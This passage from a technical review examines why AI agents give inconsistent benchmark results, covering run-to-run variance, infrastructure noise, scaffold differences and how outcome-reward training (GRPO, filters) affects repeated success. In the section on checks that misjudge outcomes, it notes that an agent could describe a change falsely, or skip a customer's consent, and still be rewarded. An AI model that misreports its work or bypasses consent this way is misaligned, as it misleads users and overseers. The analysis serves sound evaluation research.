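| Plan drawn from earlier trials, refined once (compared with clarified instructions) | +7.5* | −1.1 | +4.2 |

The changes in appearance were to the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, dock position and time zone. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe them all as cosmetic, although a different time zone could conceivably matter in a task that involves dates. The changes did not alter what the agent had to do, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved fewer tasks reliably.

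Ambiguity had a larger effect. One task's instruction was "Make Times New Roman the default Font", which could mean the default for the open document or for every new document. GPT-5 changed it for the open document, but the grading program checked the default for new documents. In another task, the user asked for a "note" on a slide. Kimi 2.5 added a comment, but the program checked for speaker notes. Both agents passed on the next attempt after a simulated user explained what was wrong.

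The gain from clarified instructions comes partly from easier tasks. A language model rewrote each instruction after reading the program that grades the task, and people corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites, 20 because the rewrite made the task impossible and five because it gave away the answer. One of the remaining rewrites gives the web address of a researcher's profile, which removes a search as well as any ambiguity about which page to use. The retries also depended on the agent learning from the benchmark's grader that it had failed, and an agent in real use has no such grader.

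In the last experiment, a language model compared successful and failed trials of each task and wrote advice and a step-by-step plan for the next attempts. GPT-5 improved in both rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved significantly fewer tasks reliably after the first round and recovered most of the loss after the second. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude often works by writing code, whose effects don't show on the screen, so the model writing the plan had an incomplete account of what had worked.

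## Run-to-run differences in coding and terminal benchmark scores

In this section, a run is one trial of every task in a benchmark. Coding benchmarks have no simulated customer, so the same agent's results differ between runs only because of the agent and the computers that run and grade it. These differences matter for whole leaderboards as well as single tasks, because people choose between agents by average scores that may be only a few points apart.

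### How a score is produced and what changes on a rerun

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs that users reported in real open-source projects. For each bug, the test program starts a container (an isolated working environment), loads the project as it was before the fix and gives the agent the bug report. The agent reads and edits files until it finishes or reaches a limit. The program then runs automated tests on the edited project, and the trial passes if the tests pass. The score is the share of the 500 tasks that pass. Terminal-Bench works similarly, but its tasks cover a wider range of command-line work, such as compiling software or fitting a statistical model, and each task gets a set amount of processor power, memory and time.

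An agent can take different steps on the same task even at temperature 0. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows two such trials of a task that asks for a new method in Django, a web framework. The model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the same first 93 tokens in both, then wrote "Let me search" in one trial and "Let me check" in the other. In the first trial, the agent searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

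Resource limits can also end a trial. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task for which some models begin by installing a large set of data science packages. This works with a generous memory limit, but with a tight one the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models implement the mathematics from scratch and never reach the limit.

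When a task has a time limit, slow responses from the model's servers leave the agent less time to work. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because response times depend on traffic, but it has not measured the effect. Results can also change if a package that the agent downloads has changed since the task was written. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists this among the reasons the maintainers repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

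Grading can vary too. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, reports regrading 173 finished programs twice without changing them. The verdict changed for ten. Seven gave numerical results that were within the permitted error in one grading and outside it in another, and the other three each failed to run one time.

### The standard error of a score

For a task that the agent passes with probability p, the variance of one trial's result is p(1 − p). If the tasks are independent, the variance of the number of passes is the sum of these terms. The score is the number of passes divided by the number of tasks, N, so its run-to-run standard error is

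SE = √(Σ p(1 − p)) / N

If p(1 − p) averages 0.10, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for 500 tasks and 3.5 for 80. If two agents each do one run and have the same average p(1 − p), the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large.

| Tasks | SE of one run | SE of the difference, one run each | SE of the difference, five runs each | Runs per agent to detect a 2-point gain |
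|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 2.2 | about 49 |
| 200 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 | about 20 |
| 500 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | about 8 |

The last column uses the formula n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ², where σ is the standard error of one run and δ is the true difference. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference at the 5% significance level.

An average p(1 − p) of 0.10 corresponds to an outcome consistency of 0.60. A more consistent agent's benchmark score therefore varies less between runs. GPT-6 Astra had an outcome consistency of 0.86 on the service tasks of Li and colleagues. An agent with that consistency would have a standard error of 0.8 points on 500 tasks.

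The formula assumes that tasks fail independently, but many tasks fail together when the model's servers slow down for an evening or a cluster of machines is short of memory. Several runs on the same badly configured cluster may also produce closely matching scores that are all too low.

### Uncertainty about the choice of tasks

The run-to-run standard error doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which rerunning the agent cannot reduce. Suppose an agent passes 60% of trials on 500 tasks, and p(1 − p) averages 0.10, where p is its probability of passing a given task. The choice of tasks then contributes a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 from run-to-run variation.

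In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues ran seven models five times on each of 100 programming tasks that award partial credit. The 95% margins of error from rerunning the agents were between ±0.4 and ±1.9 points, smaller than the margins of ±3.3 to ±5.5 points from choosing a different set of tasks.

Researchers can get the margin of error wrong by treating every trial as a separate task. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) covered 495 trials of each code-writing model, five per problem. Counting these trials as independent results gave an interval about twice as wide as it should be for the same problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

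An improvement can exceed run-to-run noise without being shown to carry over to other code repositories. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a new version of a small coding agent solved 21 more trials than the old one, a gain of 4.1 points. This was 2.9 standard deviations of run-to-run noise, so the two versions very probably differ on the 128 tasks tested. But those tasks came from only 19 repositories. When the researchers resampled repositories to test whether the gain would carry over to others, the p-value was 0.0405, above their limit of 0.025.

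### Measured spreads

Bjarnason and colleagues conducted the largest of these repeated-run studies. They tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of a combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored between 28.8% and 32.4% in one scaffold. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. On 500 tasks, that median implies an average p(1 − p) of 0.11, close to the 0.10 in the table.

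At temperature 0, the variance between runs was at least as large as with ordinary sampling, and DeepSWE-preview's average score in the same scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. These models are much weaker than the 2026 leaders, so the spread may be different for a newer agent.

A few total scores can give a misleading estimate of the spread between runs. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs with GPT-4 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and describes the variance as relatively low. The scores ranged from 17.3% to 18.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. The paper's pass@k figures suggest a larger spread. The difference between pass@2 and pass@1 equals the average of p(1 − p), and it was 23.89% − 17.94%, or about 0.06. Over 300 tasks, this gives a standard error of 1.4 points, almost three times the observed standard deviation. The six totals were probably unusually close by chance.

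Vrdoljak and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1's results varied more within tasks than any other model's, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points, yet its run-to-run margin was the smallest, at ±0.4. They explain that the variability averages out across tasks, but averaging over 100 tasks and five runs should still leave a margin of about ±1.5 or more, so the published figure is probably too low. A better way to estimate run-to-run variance is to add up p(1 − p) across the pass-or-fail tasks, where p is the agent's probability of passing each one. If an agent passes a task c times in n trials, the unbiased estimate of p(1 − p) is c(n − c)/(n(n − 1)), which is 0.2 for four passes in five.

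The variation also depends on what a benchmark measures. On *Accelerate Bench*, where speed counts, the standard deviation over three runs was 2.5 points for one agent and 4.4 for another. About a third of the variance between runs came from differences in repeated evaluations of the same finished programs, but three runs are too few to measure that share precisely.

### How much comes from the infrastructure alone

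Anthropic tested how container resources affect scores by running one Claude model, in one scaffold, on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting gave each container exactly the resources the task specified and shut it down as soon as it used more. The most generous setting had no limit, and its success rate was 6 percentage points higher than at the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

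Extra memory contributed to this gap by making the test more stable up to a point and easier beyond it. When Anthropic raised the memory limit from the specified amount to three times that amount, the share of trials that ended in an infrastructure error fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the specification, errors fell by another 1.6 points and success rose by almost 4 points, because the agent could use methods that needed more memory than the tighter limits allowed.

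On SWE-bench, Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each and found that scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. If p(1 − p), where p is a task's chance of passing, averaged 0.10, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.9 points, so this result alone could be due to chance. But scores rose with each increase in memory, which makes a small real effect more likely.

Anthropic recommends publishing a guaranteed resource allocation and a separate, higher ceiling for each task, and treating leads of under 3 points sceptically until the testers' settings match. Terminal-Bench's maintainers followed this method for version 4.0, running the tasks with ample spare resources and then choosing settings that did not affect the scores. They also gave the agent eight hours for every task, and leading models now rarely or never run out of time.

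### The same model measured by different testers

In September 2026, several testers published scores for GPT-6 Astra on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models, gives OpenAI's own figure as 57.9%. Anthropic's comparison table has the same number, probably copied from OpenAI's result rather than measured in a new test. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, ran every task three times and got 59.1%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page lists 58.2% ± 2.8 in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. In a separate test, also in Codex, Artificial Analysis (2026) got 56%.

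A score of 57.9% matches 191 passes in 330 trials, or five trials per task, and 58.2% matches 192 passes, so the two scores could differ by a single trial. The 57.9% cannot come from a single run of the 66 tasks, because 38 passes would give 57.6% and 39 would give 59.1%.

If the ±2.8 is a 95% margin for five trials per task, one run has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The 1.2-point difference between 57.9% and 59.1% then has a 95% interval from −3.4 to +5.8, so the two setups probably do not differ by ten points. The two scores are not enough to tell which is closer to the truth, or whether the difference comes from chance, the scaffold or the machines. The difference also doesn't measure run-to-run spread, because the setup changed too. Astra may also have passed different tasks in the two tests.

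Changing the scaffold can matter much more. According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Anthropic got about 81% with a simpler scaffold. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists the model at 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2. The four scores span almost ten percentage points.

Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 87.64% and Astra second with 87.27%. On 89 tasks with three trials each, those scores correspond to 234 and 233 passes out of 267, so the order may depend on one trial.

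### One run, the mean of several, or the best

According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most researchers run an agent once per task and report the share of tasks it passed. With the median spread they measured, detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. A single run is enough to detect only large differences, of around 10 points.

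Newer leaderboards now commonly report the mean of several runs. Artificial Analysis averages three, and Terminal-Bench asks submitters for five trials of each task. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) runs each of its eight baseline settings three times and uses the spread of each as a noise floor. To save money, it compares single runs of the modified agents with that floor. This assumes that a modification does not change the agent's consistency, which the researchers checked by repeating nine of the 15 modified settings.

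Reporting the best of several runs raises the score without improving the agent. If each of five runs has a standard error of 1.4 points, the highest will be about 1.6 points above the true average. On an 80-task benchmark, the excess is about 4 points. The same thing happens when developers test several variants and keep the highest-scoring one. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the best of five equally good variants looked 2.4 points better than the baseline on average, purely because of this selection.

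Choosing the best trial for each task separately has a much larger effect, because it turns the score into a form of pass@k. Counting only the best of five trials per task would raise Claude Opus 5.5 from 67.3% to 80.9% on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* and Astra from 63.7% to 71.4%. Opus 5.5's lead would grow from 3.6 points to 9.5. But Astra earned full credit in all five trials on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. As in customer service, Astra repeats its results more often than a model with a similar average, so the better choice again depends on whether the work allows retries.

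Rules for discarding trials also affect the result. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran trials that reached the limit on steps or output length, which removed 27 trials of Opus 5.5 and none of Astra. If those 27 had counted as zeros alongside the 500 scored trials, Opus 5.5's average would have been about 64%, level with Astra's. The true effect is probably smaller, since an unfinished trial might have earned partial credit. Li and colleagues instead counted crashes as failures in their service tasks.

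Scores also depend on the benchmark version. Astra scored 87.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 58.2% on 4.0, which has different tasks. The maintainers now number releases according to what testers must redo. Changes to the tasks or the agent's environment require running the agents again, changes to the grading require regrading old trials, and changes to the documentation leave old scores valid.

### Research code

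Repeated trials are rarer for research tasks, which take longer and cost more. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built five tasks for *ResearchGym* from award-winning machine learning papers of 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code but kept the data, the older methods and the scoring program. The agent has to invent a method that beats the older ones, with a single graphics processor and up to 24 hours. In an earlier benchmark, CORE-Bench (Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the agent only has to reproduce published results. Garikaparthi and colleagues list its time limit as two hours and its cost as about $4, compared with $10 to $20 for ResearchGym.

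An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times. In one of the 15 trials, it beat both the older methods and the withheld published method. It therefore solved one task at least once (pass@3 of 20%) and no task in all three trials (pass^3 of zero). One success in three trials shows that the agent can solve that task, but the 95% interval for its success rate there runs from about 1% to 91%. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between what they could do occasionally and what they did reliably.

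### Whether an agent loads the same skill each time

A coding agent's path includes choosing which instructions to read. Developers can give an agent skills, files that describe a procedure, such as how to test a change. The agent first sees only each skill's name and description, and reads the procedure only if it decides the skill is relevant. It may load a skill in one trial, ignore it in the next, and complete the task both times.

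Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Roulette*, have published a plan to measure how consistently agents load skills, but no results yet. They intend to run 20,400 trials with two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in four scaffolds, varying the wording of skill descriptions, the number of competing skills and the surrounding instructions. They point out that if a job needs four skills and the agent loads each one independently 60% of the time, it will load all four in 13% of trials.

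Existing evidence of the problem is limited. Lee and colleagues cite a test of 600 skills in which the agent did not load 64 with their original descriptions, but that test did not report repeated trials under identical conditions. Their own plan starts with skills that clearly match the task, and the reference agent must load each one in 60 trials out of 60 before the main experiments begin. An agent with a 95% chance of loading a skill would pass this check only about 5% of the time. Most of the later conditions have ten trials each, and comparing two of them can detect only differences of 40 percentage points or more. A change in wording that made an agent skip a skill in one extra trial out of five would therefore probably go unnoticed.

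## Why rewarding outcomes in training leaves occasional failures

Training with an outcome reward may be slow to remove the last failures from tasks that an agent nearly always solves, even though the method seems suited to this because every failed rollout counts against the choices that led to it. For example, an agent that reads an error message correctly on most attempts is able to read it, but further training may be slow to make it do so every time. Several features of the method may explain this. Some of these explanations follow from arithmetic, others rest on measurements or are conjectures, and some experiments suggest otherwise.

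### What an average reward values

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the usual training objective as J(θ) = E_x[E_y[r]], where x is a task from the training set, y is the text the model generates, and r is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. For one task, the inner average is p, the chance of success, so J is pass^1 over the training tasks.

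A one-point gain in p adds the same amount to J whichever task it comes from, but it adds more to pass^k when p is already high, because the derivative of p^k is k·p^(k−1). Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 23 points to a task's pass^8, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 adds less than half a point.

Average reward and pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k trials of a task, are both highest when the agent succeeds on every task every time. With unlimited training and a capable enough model, training on average reward would therefore remove occasional failures too. The difference between the two matters when training stops earlier, or when progress on one kind of task limits progress on another. Suppose a developer can raise the success rate either on a group of hard tasks from 10% to 50% or on an equally large group of easy ones from 90% to 98%. Average reward would rise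 by 40 points on the hard tasks or 8 on the easy ones, while pass^8 would rise by 0.4 points on the hard tasks or 42 on the easy ones.

Training changes p only through the model's parameters. In the simplest case, an agent makes one decision, and a single score z sets its chance of choosing correctly, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). As z increases, pass^1 rises at the rate p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. pass^8 rises at the rate 8p^8(1 − p), which is highest at p = 8/9, or about 0.89.

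| Success rate p | Rate of gain in pass^1 | Rate of gain in pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.016 |
| 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.200 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.344 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.265 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.074 |

An outcome reward gives the strongest training signal on tasks that the agent solves half the time, and only a weak signal on tasks it solves 95% of the time.

All of this follows from the formulas, but they do not show how much of the inconsistency in real agents comes from the objective. Rabanser and colleagues offer indirect evidence. Calibration and safety have improved much more than consistency across model generations, so they suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and safety. That would fit the explanation, but they are inferring the developers' priorities from test scores, not training records.

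### Groups of rollouts without a failure

Li and colleagues trained their own agents with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each task, the current model generates a group of rollouts, often eight. GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

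A_i takes the place of R − b in the update rule described earlier, and the algorithm also limits how far one update can change the probabilities. If seven rollouts succeed and one fails, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each success gets a weight of +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. If all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

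If each rollout succeeds with probability p = 0.95, all eight rollouts succeed in 66% of groups (0.95^8). At p = 0.99, all eight succeed in 92% of groups, so only about one group in 13 contains a failure that the model can learn from. Very hard tasks have the same problem with successes, since at p = 0.05 all eight rollouts fail in 66% of groups.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes up for a little of this, and a lone failure gets seven times the weight of any single success. In the one-decision example, the average GRPO update at p = 0.95 is about a quarter as strong as at p = 0.5, compared with about a fifth without the division. An objective based on pass^8 would give an update about 17 times as strong at 0.95 as at 0.5.

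Larger groups are more likely to include a failure. With 32 rollouts per group and p = 0.95, only 19% of groups are all successes, but each group takes four times as much computing as a group of 8. Yue and colleagues compared groups of 8 and 32 on mathematics problems and found that the larger groups improved pass@k slightly. Pass@k is a poor measure for nearly solved tasks, though, because it is already close to 100% on them.

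The arithmetic overstates the problem if tasks share skills. An agent might learn to act on a tool's error messages by training on refund requests it gets right half the time. It could then stop ignoring error messages on requests it nearly always gets right, even if those requests never produced a useful group.

### Filters that remove nearly solved tasks

Groups with identical results waste computing power, so developers have a reason to avoid them. Li and colleagues avoided them in two ways when training three Qwen models on service tasks separate from the 507 in their benchmark.

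Before training, each model attempted the candidate tasks several times. For a task with k successes in n attempts, the model's true success rate was estimated with the probability distribution Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½). The range from 0 to 1 was divided into five bands, and each task was put in the band that held the most probability.

| Band | Success rate | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
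| Too hard | below 0.08 | dropped | dropped |
| Hard | 0.08 to 0.40 | kept | kept |
| Medium | 0.40 to 0.60 | kept | kept |
| Easy | 0.60 to 0.90 | kept | dropped |
| Too easy | 0.90 and above | dropped | dropped |

If a model passes a task in all eight attempts, there is an 81% probability that its true pass rate is above 0.90, and the task counts as too easy. If it passes seven, the task most likely falls in the easy band (60%). The two LoRA runs, which trained only a small set of added parameters, would therefore have dropped a task that the model failed once in eight attempts. Even the full fine-tuning run, which trained all parameters, used a cutoff of 0.90, close to the pass rate at which pass^8 (the chance of passing all eight attempts) has the most to gain.

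The full fine-tuning run also replaced any group whose rollouts all had the same result, a method from the 2025 algorithm DAPO. If training raised a task's success rate from 70% to 95%, the task stayed in the pool, but the run would have replaced about two thirds of its groups.

Li and colleagues report pass^1 for the trained models but not pass^20 or the number of tasks passed every time. Their standard errors and confidence intervals still allow a rough estimate of outcome consistency, as they did for the untrained models.

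| Model | Training | pass^1 before | pass^1 after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Full | 51.7% | 60.8% | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | LoRA | 32.9% | 53.2% | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | LoRA | 5.7% | 13.3% | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Both 27B models became more successful and more consistent. The 9B model became less consistent because it began to pass some trials on tasks it had almost always failed. The gains in pass^1 may be slightly overstated, because Li and colleagues report the best checkpoint (saved version) from each run.

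After training with an outcome reward, Qwen3.8-27B scored higher on average than GPT-6 Astra (60.8% against 58.3%), but its estimated consistency was much lower (0.62 against 0.86).

The filter may have contributed to that difference, but these runs cannot show whether it did, because none of them kept the nearly solved tasks. The consistency estimate also reflects only pass^1 and pass^2. Raising success rates from 50% to 80% on many tasks could produce the same estimate as raising them from 95% to 100% on others, but the effect on pass^8 would be very different.

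### Successes and failures that the check misjudges

Li and colleagues used the result of the final check as the training reward. For most of their benchmark's tasks, that result does not depend on what the agent tells the customer, and they acknowledge that an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass. The reward would then reinforce the false description along with the correct tool calls.

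Lucky successes are less of a problem, because luck evens out over many rollouts. Suppose an agent has to charge the right one of a customer's cards. It passes 95% of the time if it asks which one and 80% of the time if it guesses. If four rollouts in a group of eight ask and four guess, the update favours asking in about 51% of cases, guessing in about 8%, and neither in the rest. Over many groups, the agent learns to ask. But if asking passes 99% of the time and guessing 97%, all eight rollouts succeed in 85% of groups. The update favours neither in those groups, so the agent could keep guessing for a long time.

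Repeated training does not correct a violation that the check cannot detect. If an agent passes equally often with and without asking for the customer's consent, the reward gives it no reason to ask. Such violations don't lower pass^k on a benchmark that uses the same check, because they don't fail the trial there either. They could cause failures in real use, when a customer would have said no. Such cases may be rare, since the audit of τ²-bench shop trials described earlier found only a few, but the audit covered just two rules.

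Mistakes by the simulated customer can also lead training to penalise good behaviour. If the agent asks for an order number and the customer invents one, the agent may update the wrong order and fail. GRPO then gives a negative weight to the whole conversation, including the sensible question. These mistakes add noise that averages out if they are equally likely whatever the agent does, but if a behaviour makes them more likely, such as asking for details that the task doesn't supply, training discourages that behaviour.

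This may have happened in the Thinkingbox runs, but that is conjecture. In the benchmark, the simulated customer invented facts much more often with some agents than with others, but a different model, GPT-5 Chat, played the customer in training.

### Longer reasoning and more points of divergence

A longer chain of thought gives two trials of a task more places to diverge. At the rate of token swaps assumed earlier, lengthening a trial from 5,000 to 15,000 tokens raises the chance of divergence from 39% to 78%. These figures don't measure how many trials fail, because a model can recover from a divergence.

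In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured whether errors become less repeatable as models reason for longer. They split a model's error into bias, which repeats in every trial, and variance, which changes from trial to trial. For a pass-or-fail task with success rate p, the total squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is squared bias and p(1 − p) is variance. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance.

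Error-incoherence can rise while an agent becomes more consistent. An agent that succeeds on 60% of trials of every task has an error-incoherence of 0.60 and an outcome consistency of 0.04. One that succeeds on 95% of trials of every task has an error-incoherence of 0.95 and an outcome consistency of 0.81. Nearly all of the second agent's few failures are occasional ones. At equal accuracy, however, higher error-incoherence means lower consistency.

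They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 samples per question. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because harder questions could explain this, they also compared samples of the same question. They split the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length, and the attempts at each SWE-bench task by the number of actions. Average accuracy was similar in both halves, but the longer half was substantially more incoherent.

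On the science questions, giving the models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself made results less repeatable, a larger budget should have increased error-incoherence. Models may instead write more because they have already gone wrong. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps models backtrack and correct mistakes, but they did not test any mechanism.

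They also trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. When the models generated whole sequences of steps themselves, bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. These models received no outcome reward, so errors can build up over a long sequence without reinforcement learning. The experiments did not compare any model before and after outcome training, so it is still a conjecture that such training makes agents less consistent by lengthening their reasoning.

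### Training can also make results more repeatable

Reinforcement learning may concentrate a model on answers that it already finds some of the time. The model would then solve a smaller set of tasks more dependably, which would raise pass^k even though training rewards only the average success rate.

Yue and colleagues found signs of this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on pass@k as k rose to the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In a separate experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

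Yue and colleagues plotted the number of problems at each success rate for a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training. Training increased the number of problems with success rates near 100% and reduced the number near 10% or 20%, but it also increased the number that the model never solved. Outcomes became more consistent because success rates moved towards both ends of the range.

Suppose a model solves every task half the time before training. After training, it solves 60% of the tasks with 90% reliability and never solves the rest. Its average success rate (pass^1) rises only from 50% to 54%, but its chance of succeeding in all eight trials (pass^8) rises from 0.4% to 26%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight trials (pass@8) falls from 99.6% to 60%, so the training has made it less useful for work that allows retries.

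The same study also shows how far outcome training can fall short of dependable success. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with six algorithms, including GRPO and DAPO. With every algorithm, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. On new problems of the same kind as the training set, the gap ranged only from 42.6 to 43.9 points across the algorithms. This similarity is consistent with the gap coming from the objective that all six share, but it doesn't prove it, because pass@256 also counts problems that the original model solves only once in 256 attempts, sometimes by guessing.

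Yue and colleagues tested single answers to fixed problems, without tools or a customer, and did not measure pass^k. They suggest that training with several rounds of interaction might produce different results. The Thinkingbox runs used such interaction, and the estimated consistency of both 27B models rose. This supports the idea that outcome training can make agents more repeatable. It does not show that training narrows the range of tasks they can solve, because Li and colleagues do not report pass@20 for the trained models.

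Training does not have to reduce the number of tasks a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds teacher guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Such training might lower outcome consistency at first, because a model is likely to solve newly learned problems only occasionally.

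Among the strongest agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 show the pattern that concentration would produce. Compared with either GPT-5.4 or Kimi-K3, each had fewer Thinkingbox tasks that it passed at least once, but far more that it passed in all 20 trials.

To attribute this to outcome rewards, a researcher would need to compare each model with its version from before reinforcement learning, as Yue and colleagues did with open models. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed enough about the training of Astra and Opus 5 to allow that comparison. They may have rewarded repeated success directly, kept nearly solved tasks in the training set, or made some other change. The cap on response length could also explain some of the tasks these two models never passed.

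## Training agents for repeated success

Ordinary outcome rewards give little signal on tasks that an agent nearly always solves, so developers who want repeated success may have to train differently. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 have the model learn from written example conversations, live conversations with a simulated customer, corrected rollouts, or rewards that include the cost of the service. All four raised pass^1 on customer-service benchmarks, but a higher pass^1 does not by itself make an agent more consistent. A higher pass^k does not prove greater consistency either, because pass^k tends to rise whenever pass^1 does.

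### Checking a gain in pass^k against the gain in pass^1

A simple check of consistency is to compare the ratio of pass^4 to pass^1 before and after training. The ratio is 1 for an agent that always passes the same tasks and always fails the rest, and low for one that passes many tasks only occasionally. However, the ratio also rises with the average success rate. If every task has the same success rate p, the ratio is p³, so improving from 40% to 60% raises it from 0.06 to 0.22.

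The check therefore needs an estimate of the pass^4 that a higher average alone would produce. A beta distribution can supply one. It describes the success rates of a benchmark's tasks with their mean, m, and a number s that is small when most tasks are nearly always passed or nearly always failed. Under this distribution:

pass^4 = m × (ms + 1)/(s + 1) × (ms + 2)/(s + 2) × (ms + 3)/(s + 3)

The calculation fits s to the scores before training, then uses the same s with the mean after training to predict pass^4. If the measured pass^4 is well above the prediction, training made the agent more repeatable than its higher average explains. The estimate is rough, and on benchmarks of 50 to 150 tasks a difference of two or three points means little.

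### Imitating synthetic conversations

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example conversations token by token. Cho, Jeong and Park (2026), in *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale*, generated these conversations with GPT-OSS-120B. Their original pipeline gave an agent the whole task at once, and the agent usually finished it with little conversation. They then hid the task from the agent and had a simulated user reveal it one or two requests at a time. With the same source of tools, the average conversation grew from about 13 turns to 22. In their final version, the tools queried databases, so the model learned from real results instead of invented ones.

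One study trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, on new data and tested them on τ²-bench. The 30B model's pass^1 rose from 22.8% to 42.1% on telecom tasks and from 54.4% to 57.8% on retail tasks, and stayed at 56.0% on airline tasks. When trained instead on APIGen, an existing set of synthetic conversations, the same model scored lower on telecom (33.3%) but higher on retail (60.5%). Part of the new training data came from τ²-bench's own databases, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the test.

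Cho and colleagues plot pass^k for each business and conclude that their training makes tool use more consistent, because the trained models' curves are higher. But a higher average success rate would also raise the curves. For instance, if s in telecom were 2.1 (the value that fits another small model on the same tasks), raising the average from 22.8% to 42.1% would by itself increase pass^4 from about 4.5% to 13.7%. The paper doesn't print pass^4 values, so the ratio check is not possible and the claim about consistency remains unproven.

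Imitation has one advantage for consistency. A successful example updates the model even if it already solves that task 95% of the time, whereas GRPO makes no update from a group of eight successful rollouts. But with imitation the model also learns habits that do not transfer, as the preparatory stage of the next method illustrates.

### Reinforcement learning with a simulated customer

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with reasoning mode switched off. The models first learned to imitate about 2,000 synthetic conversations. They then trained with GRPO on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with GPT-4o playing the customer. Each task had eight rollouts, which were rewarded based on their outcome.

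| Qwen3-32B on τ²-bench | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 50.2% | 58.2% | 67.3% |
| Airline | 23.5% | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| Telecom | 24.8% | 19.3% | 28.3% |

The model practised on the original versions of the shop and airline tasks, which probably explains much of the difference between its gains there and its 3.5-point gain in telecom. Imitation made the model worse at telecom, which the examples did not resemble, and reinforcement learning recovered the loss.

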